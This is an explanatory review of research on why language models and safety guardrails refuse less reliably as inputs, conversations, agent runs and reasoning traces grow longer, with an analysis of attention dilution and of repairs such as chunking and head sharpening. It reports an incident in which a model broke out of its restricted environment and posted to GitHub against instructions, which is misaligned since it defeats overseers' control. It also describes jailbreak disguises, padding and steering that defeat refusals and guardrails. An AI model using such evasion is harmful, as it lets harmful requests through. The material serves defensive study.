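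Input length made little difference to most models when requests were stated outright. Eleven of the 15 still gave safe responses at least 96% of the time at 64,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100% to 55%, accounts for more than half of the average decline.

Having to infer the aim reduced safety more than length did. The average model lost about 45 points from it before any text was added, then another 13 as the input grew longer. Almost all of that second loss came within the first 16,000 tokens, and the next 48,000 made hardly any difference on average. But models differed widely. GPT-oss-120b kept getting worse, GPT-5.2 partly recovered, and Qwen3-Next-80B was safer with added text than without it.

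The decline extends beyond the first 100 requests. Fu and colleagues ran three of the models on all 520 AdvBench requests, and the rate of safe responses to inferred aims fell from 80.6% to 57.1% and then 47.3% as length increased. Here the second increase in length still lowered the rate by almost ten points. Two models also became less safe with length on requests from HarmBench.

Extra reasoning reduced the effect of length but did not remove it. Even at high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120b's share of safe responses to inferred aims fell from 92% with no added text to 63% at 64,000 tokens.

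Fu and colleagues also tested whether the models could still infer harmless aims from the same kinds of scattered text. GPT-oss-20b identified these aims correctly 95% to 100% of the time at every length. Over the same lengths, its rate of safe responses to harmful aims fell from 89% to 48%. It could evidently still piece the information together, so poor reading doesn't explain why it became less safe.

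The same check makes the results for outright requests look less reassuring. When a harmless request appeared in full in the text, GPT-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 95% to 75% at 64,000 tokens. Its safe rate for harmful requests at that length was 99%, but a model that misses a harmful request gets the same score as one that finds it and refuses. GPT-oss-20b may have missed some of the harmful requests, which could hide a drop in how often it refuses the ones it finds. The accuracy figures are all multiples of 5%, which suggests a small sample.

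### Documents on the same subject

The books in that experiment had nothing to do with the harmful requests. In ordinary use, people are more likely to ask about a document they have just supplied. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this situation. Crowd workers collected web documents on topics such as fraud, self-harm and racial bias, and wrote instructions likely to elicit unsafe answers. The benchmark's 1,543 cases average 5,424 words, and the instructions include questions and requests for summaries, rewriting and role play.

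Lu and colleagues tested 16 models, most of them from 2024, and all scored lower on safety with the documents than with the instructions alone. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89.9% safe to 77.7%, GPT-4o from 73.7% to 40.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 74.2% to 13.4%.

The scoring exaggerates these declines. Lu and colleagues tested each long case twice, with the instruction before the document and after it, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe. The short version needed only one safe answer. If a model gives a safe answer with probability $p$ each time, and the two answers are independent, the long score will be

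$$p^2$$

even if length has no effect. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, this would turn 89.9% into about 81%, which is close to the 77.7% it actually scored. For Llama-3.1-8B, it would turn 74.2% into only 55%, far above the measured 13.4%. A model's two answers are probably related, so the true distortion is likely to be smaller. The scoring could therefore explain much of the decline for the safest model but not for the weakest ones.

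Missing material may also have inflated the scores on short inputs. A model can hardly summarise or rewrite a document it doesn't have, so some of its answers may have been safe only because the document was missing.

Two smaller experiments avoid most of these problems. In the first, Lu and colleagues tested four models on 400 instructions with no document, random words, an unrelated document or the original document. The added text was always the same length. All four models were least safe with the original document. Random words and unrelated documents had similar effects. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the original document was clearly worse than either, but the text's content mattered much less for the two Llama-3.1 models.

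The second experiment varied length in 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words. The researchers ranked the paragraphs by relevance and kept only the most relevant ones up to a set length. The safety of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini fell sharply with the first 500 words and then hardly changed, while the safety of the Llama-3.1 models kept falling as the documents grew. Because each increase added text that was less relevant than what came before, the Llama models' decline looks like an effect of length itself. The GPT-4o models may be sensitive mainly to content.

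### Long conversations

In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In the post's example, a model correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages it eventually gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI published no measurements of the effect at the time.

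Salmani and Lewis (2026) studied much more hostile conversations in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and the guardrail Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply as safe or unsafe. The long version had 2,500 conversations for each model and request, and each conversation had 51 replies from the model under test.

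Averaged across the six combinations of model and request, the share of safe replies fell from about 96% at the first reply to about 49% by the sixth and about 30% by the last, 45 exchanges later. Most of the decline came in the first six replies. Six replies don't usually make a very long context, so the early decline is probably due more to the user's persistence than to the number of tokens.

Salmani and Lewis don't claim to have isolated the effect of length. Each new turn adds text, but it also repeats the pressure and leaves another of the model's replies in the context. They found that the simulated user's messages became safer, according to the guardrail, while the model's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the history of the conversation matters as well as the latest message, although a message that looks harmless can still pursue a harmful aim. The labels are also uncertain,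 because guardrails can miss more harm in long texts and a hostile conversation could make a borderline reply look worse. A control in which the user talked about something harmless between two identical requests would help separate the effect of length from that of persistence.

The model's own earlier replies could be a large part of the problem. Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their context without further training, which is called in-context learning. Fu and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2024 work on many-shot jailbreaking, which found that the more examples of compliance a context contains, the more likely a model is to comply. A long conversation in which the model has already given way several times contains such examples, even if nobody put them there deliberately. They also cite later work suggesting that length matters in these attacks even when the added text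 is harmless or meaningless repetition, so examples may not explain the whole effect.

Developers' tests often combine length with bad examples. OpenAI's November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, describes the offline tests for mental health and self-harm as typically very long conversations that contain undesirable replies from earlier models. Such a test can show whether a model recovers from a conversation that has already gone wrong, but a low score could come from the length, the examples or both. OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates*, released in 2026, also includes mental-health tests with simulated adversarial users, so the model presumably has to deal with the consequences of its own replies.

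OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. The announcement gives no starting rates. If these are relative gains, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The announcement also doesn't compare long conversations with short ones, so it doesn't show how much the gap that OpenAI described in 2025 has narrowed.

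These tests also show that a longer context can make refusal easier. A request that looks ordinary on its own may be clearly dangerous after an earlier message about hurting someone. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use such information, and ChatGPT now keeps short notes about serious risks between conversations. With these changes, safe responses across several conversations improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm on GPT-5.5 Instant. Some failures in long conversations may therefore occur because a model misses earlier evidence of harm, rather than because its tendency to refuse has weakened.

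Anthropic also tests conversations separately from single requests. It describes its tests of Claude Opus 4.7 as extended exchanges that use gradual escalation, reframed requests and changes of context to try to draw out harmful behaviour. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports overall performance similar to Claude Sonnet 4.6's, though the newer model tends to raise concerns earlier in a conversation. Comparing such results with scores on single requests wouldn't isolate the effect of length, because the conversations also use more manipulative tactics.

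### Rules and requests in long agent runs

An agent's context fills up even when nobody is trying to manipulate the agent. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran 12 models through a harmless website-debugging session. Near the start, each model read a document with eight formatting rules. Five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points, and three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply.

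Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included the incident number every time. Two other models also broke prohibitions more often than requirements, while Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any length. Requirements may hold up better because each reply with an incident number gives the model another example to copy, whereas the absence of bullet points is much less noticeable.

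Gamage also tried to separate the effect of length from that of content. One condition added descriptions of 20 extra cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. Another added descriptions that were at least as long but unrelated to cloud operations. The cloud tools increased failures by about 13 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7 points in Llama 3.3 70B, and their content accounted for 62% to 100% of the increase. Gamage didn't run this control on Mistral Large 3, so the cause of its decline is still unknown.

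These results are only indirectly relevant to refusing harmful requests, because developers train refusal into a model over many examples, while Gamage's models were given their rules once, in a document. The results are more relevant to companies that rely on written instructions to control an agent, such as telling it never to reveal a password.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a related problem in an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and training them to remember helped the model stay aligned for longer. In one incident, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and published them on GitHub. The benchmark it was working on contained instructions to use GitHub,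 so the model may have remembered OpenAI's instruction but followed the benchmark's. The length of the run also mattered, because earlier models had given up before they found a weakness in the environment.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tests refusal most directly, using agents that read images as well as text. Across three benchmarks, the agents failed to refuse unsafe requests more often as output from their tools accumulated. Repeating the original request and image just before the final decision reduced these failures, so the agents could still recognise at least some of these requests as unsafe after a long run. But repetition increases the request's share of the context and places it closer to the answer, so this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

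## Dilution: the harmful text gets a smaller share of attention

Adding text to a context leaves less attention for a harmful request, unless the model scores the request far above everything around it. Researchers call this effect "dilution" and often use it to explain why safety behaviour fails in long contexts. The evidence is fairly strong for guardrails that read padded text, but much weaker for models that write long reasoning traces.

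### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose a context contains $n$ tokens and $k$ of them belong to the harmful text. An attention head gives every harmful token a score $a$ points higher than the score $s$ it gives all the others. The common factor $e^s$ cancels in the softmax, so the harmful text's share of attention is

$$A=\frac{k\,e^{s+a}}{k\,e^{s+a}+(n-k)\,e^{s}}=\frac{k\,e^{a}}{k\,e^{a}+n-k}$$

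With an advantage of 3, each harmful token gets $e^3$, or about 20 times, the attention of an ordinary token, so 50 harmful tokens get as much as about 1,000 ordinary ones. That is 83% of the attention in a 250-token context, which has only 200 other tokens, but 3% in a 32,000-token context, which has 31,950. The table gives the share for 50 harmful tokens at three levels of advantage.

| Score advantage | 250 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
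|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 83% | 34% | 3% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 99% | 82% |

The share depends only on the ratio of $k\,e^a$ to $n-k$. If the other text grows 160-fold, $e^a$ must also grow 160-fold to keep the share at 83%. The advantage $a$ therefore has to rise by the natural logarithm of 160, about 5, from 3 to roughly 8.

*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves a general version of this result. In the worst case, where a constant fraction of the other tokens score almost as high as the target, the target's score advantage has to grow with the logarithm of the context length to guarantee it a fixed share of attention. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the same logarithmic growth for softmax. It also studies a replacement for softmax that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, however many there are.

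How much dilution occurs depends on what the added text is. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured the advantages in the 1–2% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's attention heads that do most to retrieve information from the context. A passage containing the answer to a question scored 7 to 10 points above a repeated filler sentence, but only 2 to 3 points above passages on the same subject that lacked the answer. With these figures, the formula would give 50 relevant tokens 63% to 97% of the attention among 32,000 tokens of filler, but only 1% to 3% among 32,000 tokens on the same subject. However, the questions were factual, and the heads that retrieve answers may not be the ones that matter for refusal.

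### Padding compared with repetition

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of dilution in a safety system. In LongGuard, they compared padding unsafe passages with Wikipedia text to repeating the passages until they reached the same length. They took the unsafe passages, along with safe ones that they padded in the same way, from 17 existing benchmarks and made texts of 256 to 32,768 words. Before padding, they removed any Wikipedia text that at least one of several guardrails flagged.

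The tests covered 15 guardrails, counting two Qwen3Guard models twice because each has a strict and a loose setting. With padding, average unsafe recall (the share of unsafe texts flagged) fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest. With repetition, it fell from 85% to 68%. The guardrails flagged safe texts at nearly the same average rate as before, so long padding mostly made them judge more unsafe texts as safe.

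If length has the same effect in both conditions, it explains 18 points of the 51-point fall with padding, and the shrinking harmful share explains the other 33. That 33-point estimate for dilution is probably too high, because repetition also puts harmful text at the very start and end, where guardrails detect it more easily. Chen and colleagues also repeated only unsafe passages, so some guardrails may have flagged the texts simply for being strange. Repeating a safe passage hundreds of times would have tested for that. Dilution doesn't explain the 18-point fall with repetition, which is possibly due to lengths beyond those in training.

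Guardrails varied a great deal. The table gives unsafe recall with padding, in percent.

| Guardrail | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 33.5 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 25.1 |
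| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5 | 21.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 |

LlamaGuard3 lost almost half of its recall by 1,024 words, while PolyGuard had lost hardly any by 4,096. NemotronGuardV2 recovered slightly between 4,096 and 32,768 words. Dilution alone can't explain that recovery, because the harmful text's share was still shrinking.

The decline doesn't depend on using Wikipedia text as padding. In a smaller test of six guardrails, recall fell by 41 points with padding from real chat conversations, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese text.

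Chen and colleagues found that guardrails detected a harmful passage more often when the padding resembled it than when the padding was unrelated. Average recall was 2 to 4 points higher, and 14 of the 15 guardrails improved. This fits the simple formula badly. If text on the same subject competes more strongly for attention, as in the question-answering experiment, it should hide the passage better. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the guardrail sensitive to the risky subject. The effect is small compared with that of length, but it means that the verdict depends on the surrounding text as well as on attention to the harmful passage.

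### From attention to the verdict

Chen and colleagues then measured attention in six of the guardrails, starting with the token at which the guardrail produces its verdict. They summed that token's attention to the harmful passage and averaged the result over all heads and layers. This average fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest texts, depending on the guardrail. Attention to the padding rose, while attention to the guardrail's own instructions and other fixed tokens changed little. With repetition, the harmful text received more attention in the longest texts than in the shortest.

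The next step in the chain is the logit margin. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The margin compares the scores for the two verdicts:

$$m=\ell(\text{unsafe})-\ell(\text{safe})$$

A guardrail flags a text when the margin $m$ is positive. With padding, the average margin on unsafe texts fell in all six guardrails, and in several of them the margins of many texts went from positive to negative. With repetition, most margins stayed level or rose slightly.

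Attention, margin and recall would all decline together even if length affected each of them separately, so Chen and colleagues also calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities are related after controlling for a third, here the logarithm of length. They used 48 averages, one for each of the six guardrails at each of eight lengths. The partial correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall.

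These figures are consistent with attention affecting the margin and the margin affecting the verdict, but Chen and colleagues say they don't establish "strict causality". Margin and recall are almost bound to be linked, because the sign of the margin decides the verdict. The 48 averages also come from only six guardrails. A better guardrail might both attend more to harmful text and catch more of it, which would produce a correlation even if attention had no effect on the verdict. Calculating the correlations within each guardrail would rule this out.

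Interventions give stronger evidence. In texts of roughly 8,000 words or more, Chen and colleagues hid all the padding, so the guardrails could attend only to the harmful passage and their own instructions. Recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they showed the guardrails an equal amount of padding instead of the harmful passage, recall fell to 24.0%, so attending to less text doesn't by itself explain the gain.

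The 24% is high for guardrails that could no longer see the harmful passage. False alarms may account for most of that figure, since the same six guardrails flagged about 17% of safe texts across the whole benchmark. Guardrails probably also flag some very long harmful texts without detecting the harmful passage. If so, detection falls more with length than the recall figures suggest.

Hiding the padding changes many things at once. A narrower intervention changed only the attention of selected heads. Chen and colleagues first measured how selective each head is, by comparing its attention per token to the harmful passage and to the padding:

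$$\sigma=\frac{A_{\text{harmful}}/k}{A_{\text{padding}}/(n-k)}$$

In the simple formula above, $\sigma$ is exactly $e^a$. The selected heads are the 5% that ranked highest across all lengths. Most of them sit a little past the middle of the model, and they are largely present in the general-purpose models that developers turned into guardrails. Guardrail training mainly strengthened these heads' attention to harmful text.

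When Chen and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the harmful passage by 2, 4 and 8, recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads lowered recall by at most 0.3 points. The selected heads' attention to the passage therefore affects the verdict, and larger increases have a larger effect.

The effect is also modest. An eightfold boost is larger than the average fall in attention, yet it recovered only 6.4 points, compared with 22.5 points from hiding the padding. If lost attention on these heads were the whole problem, the boost should have recovered most of the loss. It may have recovered so little because it changed only what the verdict token attends to directly. Padding can also alter the activations at other tokens, which the verdict token then attends to. Heads outside the top 5% may matter as well.

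### Why attention falls less than the formula predicts

In the example with an advantage of 3, the harmful text's share falls from 83% to 3%, or 27-fold. The measured fall over a similar range of lengths was only three- to fivefold. Averaging over heads that differ widely could explain most of the gap. If one head in five had an advantage of 8 and the others an advantage of 3, the average share would fall from 87% to 19%, or 4.6-fold. Attention in the guardrails was uneven in this way, with the 5% of heads that attended most to the harmful passage accounting for 28% to 52% of all the attention it received.

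Longer harmful passages also lose less of their share. With 150 harmful tokens instead of 50, and the same advantage of 3, the share falls 11-fold, from 97% to 9%. The source benchmarks contain both very short questions and responses of several hundred words.

Fixed tokens reduce the fall further. Many heads give a large part of their attention to the first token or to the guardrail's instructions, whatever the text contains. If these tokens together weigh as much as $C$ ordinary ones, the share becomes

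$$A=\frac{k\,e^{a}}{k\,e^{a}+n-k+C}$$

When $C$ is large, the harmful text's share is small from the start, and adding padding changes the total proportionally less.

The average is therefore a poor guide to how much a guardrail's detection should worsen. A threefold fall could mean that every head lost two-thirds of its attention to the harmful text, or that a few heads kept nearly all of theirs while the rest lost almost everything. The effect on the verdict depends on which heads the guardrail uses to reach it.

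### The refusal signal in long reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is also extra text, so it could dilute a harmful request in the same way. Wu, Xiong and colleagues make this argument with the same formula, treating the trace's tokens as the padding. They also plot attention in a reasoning model and find that the original input's share shrinks as the trace grows. In their derivation, that share approaches zero as the trace grows without limit, partly because they expect the position encoding to lower the scores of distant tokens.

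The limit is of little use for predicting what happens in traces of a few thousand tokens, and refusal rates don't fall with attention. When Wu, Xiang and colleagues fixed traces at lengths from 100 to 16,000 tokens, refusal rates stayed level, although the formula predicts that attention to a 50-token request with an advantage of 3 would fall from 91% to 6% over that range. The request may have kept a much larger advantage, the trace may have restated it, or the model may have decided to refuse early and carried that decision through the trace. In any of these cases, a long trace is not enough to undo refusal.

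Zhao and colleagues looked for dilution in the refusal signal itself, after their pilot on s1-32B linked longer reasoning to more compliance. They calculated a refusal direction for Qwen3-14B and checked that it affects behaviour. Removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless ones from 94% to 1%. They then measured how far the activation at the last token, $h_{\text{last}}$, points along this direction:

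$$R=\langle h_{\text{last}},v_{\text{refusal}}\rangle$$

Every prompt contained the same puzzle followed by a harmless request, a harmful one or a disguised harmful one. The model's full reasoning trace for the puzzle was 47,000 tokens long, and the researchers cut tokens from the middle to make versions of 1,000, 3,000, 11,000, 21,000 and 31,000 tokens. As the trace grew, the refusal signal fell for both kinds of harmful request, most of all in the later layers, but changed little for harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B showed a weaker version of the same pattern between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

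Cutting from the middle is a sensible design because every version starts and ends with the same text. But the experiment read the refusal signal at the last token of the puzzle work, before the trace turns to the request. A low signal there may mean only that the model is still working on the puzzle, and the signal could return when the trace reaches the request. The experiment also didn't record whether the model complied at each length.

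The attention measurements raise a different problem. Zhao and colleagues compared attention to the harmful request, $H$, with attention to the puzzle in the prompt, $P$. The ratio fell from 0.190 with a 1,000-token trace to 0.158 with a 4,000-token trace, a drop of about 17%. They read this as dilution. But both attention shares have the same softmax denominator, which cancels:

$$\frac{\sum_{t\in H}\alpha_t}{\sum_{t\in P}\alpha_t}=\frac{\sum_{t\in H}e^{s_t}}{\sum_{t\in P}e^{s_t}}$$

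Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention that a head gives to token $t$, and $s_t$ is the score used to compute it. Adding thousands of trace tokens reduces both shares by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The ratio can fall only if the scores change so that the head gives the puzzle more weight relative to the request. Such a change may well weaken refusal, but it is a different mechanism from dilution, and a head that focused more sharply on the request could counteract it at any length.

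Zhao and colleagues also mapped attention in ten cases where the model had started a harmful answer. Most of the attention went to the puzzle reasoning and little to the harmful request. The maps measure the request's share directly, but without matching cases in which the model refused, we can't tell whether the share is low only when refusal fails.

Attention to a harmful request can fall even when the prompt gets no longer. *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) followed an automated attack that kept revising a 60-token addition to each request. In Gemma2-9B, median attention to the request started at about 80% of its level without the addition and ended at about 30%. The addition stayed the same length, so most of the total drop came from its content. Low attention and failed refusals occurred together across several kinds of attack, but length did not cause them.

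### Removing attention heads

To test whether attention matters for the refusal signal, Zhao and colleagues removed attention heads from Qwen3-14B. They selected the 60 heads in layers 15 to 35 whose attention ratio fell most clearly as the trace grew. In their plots, removing six of these heads weakened the refusal signal more than removing six random heads did, and removing heads from layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than removing heads from later layers.

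The selected heads evidently carry information that the refusal signal depends on. But the experiment doesn't show that lost attention to the harmful text in these heads caused the model to comply in any particular case, because it measured the refusal signal rather than the model's answers. Removing a head is also a poor approximation of dilution, because a diluted head still contributes information, though mostly about the puzzle.

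*Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) found that switching off heads linked to safety left refusals largely in place, while drawing the same heads' attention elsewhere led models to comply. This result makes misdirected attention a more plausible cause of failed refusals, and makes experiments that remove heads less informative about this cause.

Removing attention can also break a model. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), switching off the attention layers of a small Qwen model reduced its refusal score to zero, but when the researchers read its answers, they found the same gibberish for every prompt, harmful or not. A lower refusal score is evidence about refusal only if the model still gives coherent answers, including to harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues removed far fewer heads, and their random control makes general damage less likely, but checking for it still requires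 reading the model's answers.

### More than one place for refusal

A reasoning model might still refuse after a reliable drop along the refusal direction, because it can also store its refusal in the text of the trace. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Single Direction*, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They pushed the activations away from refusal, a method called steering, and varied what happened to the trace.

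| Steering | Trace | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| While writing the answer | Original, kept fixed | 39–43% |
| While writing the answer | Removed | 70% |
| While writing the trace and the answer | Written anew | 94% |
| None | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

Steering overturned fewer than half of the refusals when the original trace was present and 70% when it was absent, so the trace must have helped the model keep refusing. In the last row, the activations were left unchanged, but a trace written under steering still made the model comply in almost half of the cases.

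Simple dilution doesn't easily explain this. The trace adds tokens that compete with the request for attention, but those tokens strengthen the refusal when they contain reasons to refuse. The long trace in Zhao and colleagues' experiment was about a puzzle and contained no such reasons. The trace's content may therefore matter more than how much attention it takes from the request.

The evidence comes from one small model with little documented safety training. Yang and colleagues report the best result over many layers for each kind of steering, and they didn't test whether particular sentences in the trace were responsible. Still, the differences between conditions are large.

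Refusal may also involve more than one direction in the activations. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang and Miehling, 2026) finds that one direction is enough to control safety refusals, but several distinct directions work about equally well. Even five directions together were not enough to control refusals in general contexts. So a measurement along one direction could fall while the model keeps refusing through another. Zhao and colleagues showed that their direction can control Qwen3-14B's refusals, but the model's natural refusals may not depend on that direction alone.

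### Splitting the text into pieces

Another way to test dilution is to raise the harmful text's share of attention without retraining the model. If dilution causes the failures, detection should recover. The simplest method is chunked detection, in which a guardrail reads a long text in separate windows of 64 to 512 words and flags the whole text if it flags any window. A 50-word harmful passage makes up 0.15% of a 32,768-word text but about 20% of a 256-word window.

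Chen and colleagues scored the six guardrails with F1, which combines unsafe recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Without any repair, the average F1 fell from 82.7 at 256 words to 40.2 at 32,768. Splitting the input into 256-word windows kept it at 78.1 at the greatest length, recovering about nine-tenths of the loss. Dilution predicts this result, but chunking would work just as well if the guardrails failed because of the total length or the position of the harmful passage, since it spares them from reading any long input.

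Chunking also causes more false alarms, because each window is another chance to make a mistake. If errors were independent, a guardrail that wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless windows would flag about 23% of harmless texts with 64 windows. In the experiment, the guardrails flagged 35% of the longest safe texts when they used 512-word windows and 75% when they used 64-word windows. The rate could be higher for ordinary documents, because the researchers had already screened the Wikipedia padding for anything that guardrails might flag.

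A guardrail that reads one window at a time can also fail when no single window looks harmful. It would probably miss input like Fu and colleagues' scattered fragments, which suggested a harmful aim only in combination.

### Sharpening attention

LongGuard's other repair, head sharpening, acts directly on the attention weights, so it tests dilution more closely. It divides a head's scores by a number $\tau$ below 1 before the softmax, which turns the advantage $a$ in the simple formula into $a/\tau$. With $\tau=0.5$, an advantage of 3 becomes 6, and the share of 50 harmful tokens in a 32,000-token context rises from 3% to 39%. Sharpening can be applied without knowing where the harmful text is, but it helps only on heads that already give that text higher scores. Chen and colleagues therefore sharpened only the most selective 1%, 5% or 10% of heads.

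At 32,768 words, the best sharpening setting raised the average F1 from 40.2 to 56.2. This recovered less than two-fifths of the loss, while chunking recovered nine-tenths. Sharpening also helped slightly at 256 words, where there is little dilution to undo, so part of its benefit may be unrelated to length. Sharpening 10% of the heads very strongly reduced performance on short texts to below the original level.

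For practical use, Chen and colleagues gave each repair preset settings, chosen by the length of the text and whether it is a prompt or a response. They applied the repair only to texts that the guardrail had not already flagged. The table gives the averages for the six guardrails on held-out LongGuard texts.

| Method | F1 | Safe texts flagged | Tokens processed at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
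| No repair | 64.9 | 16.9% | 1× |
| Chunked detection | 82.0 | 29.4% | 2.9× |
| Head sharpening | 76.4 | 21.9% | 1.8× |

Chunking raised the average score by 22 points and sharpening raised it by 13 across five test sets, including two built from long-context attacks and two from padded model responses. Nearly all of the gain came from guardrails that had handled long inputs poorly. PolyGuard, which did not have this problem, gained about 1 point from sharpening and nothing from chunking. Sharpening requires access to the guardrail's internal attention, so it works only for models whose weights the user has.

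Sharpening may have to be restricted to selected heads. Gao and colleagues sharpened all the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with $\tau=0.9$, a much gentler setting, and it answered questions less accurately at every mix of padding they tried. They think the change disrupts a model trained with ordinary softmax. An alternative is to make the scaling depend on length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a method that multiplies the scores by $c \log n$, where $c$ is a constant, which turns $e^a$ into $n^{ac}$. When $ac$ is at least 1, the weight of the relevant text grows at least as fast as the padding, so its share no longer disappears. The paper applies this to finding documents, and it is not known whether it would help a model refuse.

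Hu and colleagues sharpened four chat models' attention to the user's prompt. The average success rate of attacks that had all worked before fell to 51%, ranging from 28% for Gemma2-9B to 75% for Mistral-7B. The win rate of the models' ordinary answers against a reference model dropped slightly, from 83.2% to 80.7%. Hu and colleagues point out that sharpening could work either by returning attention to the harmful request or by moving it so far away that the model can no longer interpret what the user wants. Only the first would repair dilution, and a lower success rate doesn't show which one happened.

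### Repeating the request after the trace

For reasoning models, Wu, Xiong and colleagues propose Reasoning Residual Alignment, which repeats the user's original input after the trace, right before the answer. With a 50-token request, a 4,096-token trace and an advantage of 3, the repetition raises the request's share of attention from about 20% to 33%, according to the formula.

The gains depended heavily on how the request was disguised. The table gives Qwen3-8B's refusal rates in percent.

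| Disguise | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning, input repeated | Reasoning, safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 92.3 | 57.4 | 64.6 | 66.3 |
| PAP | 85.6 | 73.1 | 73.7 | 76.4 |
| ArtPrompt | 46.4 | 40.0 | 47.1 | 48.1 |

Repeating the input recovered all of the lost refusals for ArtPrompt, about a fifth for FlipAttack and almost none for PAP. Repetition strengthens the disguise as well as the request, which may be why the method does so little in some cases. Qwen3-14B had similar gains of 6.2, 0.4 and 7.6 points. However, the paper gives the same starting rates for that model elsewhere, for a prompt that induces reasoning, so it is unclear which condition the gains refer to.

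For the last column, the researchers left the input unchanged and added a fixed reminder to check whether the answer would be safe and to refuse harmful requests. Because the reminder doesn't mention the request, its extra tokens slightly lower the request's share of attention. It still restored more refusals than repeating the input did for all three disguises. Prompting the model to consider safety was therefore at least as useful as giving the request more attention.

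The results were reversed on mathematics and logic problems with distracting text. Repeating the input raised accuracy by about 3 points, while the safety reminder lowered it by less than half a point. Long traces do seem to make models lose track of the original problem somewhat, and repeating it helps. Wu, Xiong and colleagues count repetition as adding zero tokens because it needs no new instructions, but the model still has to read the whole input a second time. The extra reading is trivial for a short question, but it could double the context for a request attached to a long document.

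## Position in the context and attention sinks

Repeating a request after the reasoning trace gives it a larger share of attention, but it also moves the request next to the answer. Tests of guardrails suggest that distance from the answer isn't what weakens refusal. If it were, a harmful passage would be harder to catch at the start of a long text than at the end. In these tests, text at the start often has as much effect as text at the end, and text in the middle usually has the least.

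### Lost in the middle

In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that language models' accuracy was high when the relevant passage came at the start or end of a long context and low when it came in between, a pattern researchers now call "lost in the middle". *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that later studies found the same U-shaped pattern for questions that combine several facts, and a larger drop in languages other than English.

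Those early results are a poor guide to current models. Strong models now get perfect or near-perfect scores on the simplest test, which asks them to retrieve one fact planted in a long text. But a model with a perfect score may still read some parts of a text less reliably than others on harder tests. Rizwan and colleagues point out that the technical report for Kimi K3, a recent model with a one-million-token context, gives benchmark scores but no measurements of where the model's attention goes.

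In LongGuard, Chen and colleagues placed each harmful passage at the start of the padded text, at the end, or a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. At every length, the guardrails caught more passages at the two ends than at the three middle positions. For user prompts, this gap in unsafe recall grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at about 16,000 words. For model responses, it grew from almost nothing to 18 points.

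Moving a passage changes neither its share of the text nor the total length, so simple dilution can't explain these gaps. Position can't explain the whole decline either. If the benchmark spreads its passages evenly over the five positions, the gaps and overall averages imply that recall fell from about 75% to 21% in the middle and, even at the ends, where it was highest, from about 78% to 46%.

Distance from the verdict is also a poor explanation. In model responses, the guardrails did best on passages at the very start, which are farthest from the verdict, and did about as badly on passages at the end as on those in the middle. Recall for passages at the end of prompts fell from 55% to 31% as prompts grew from about 16,000 to 32,000 words, even though only the chat format's fixed text separated those passages from the verdict.

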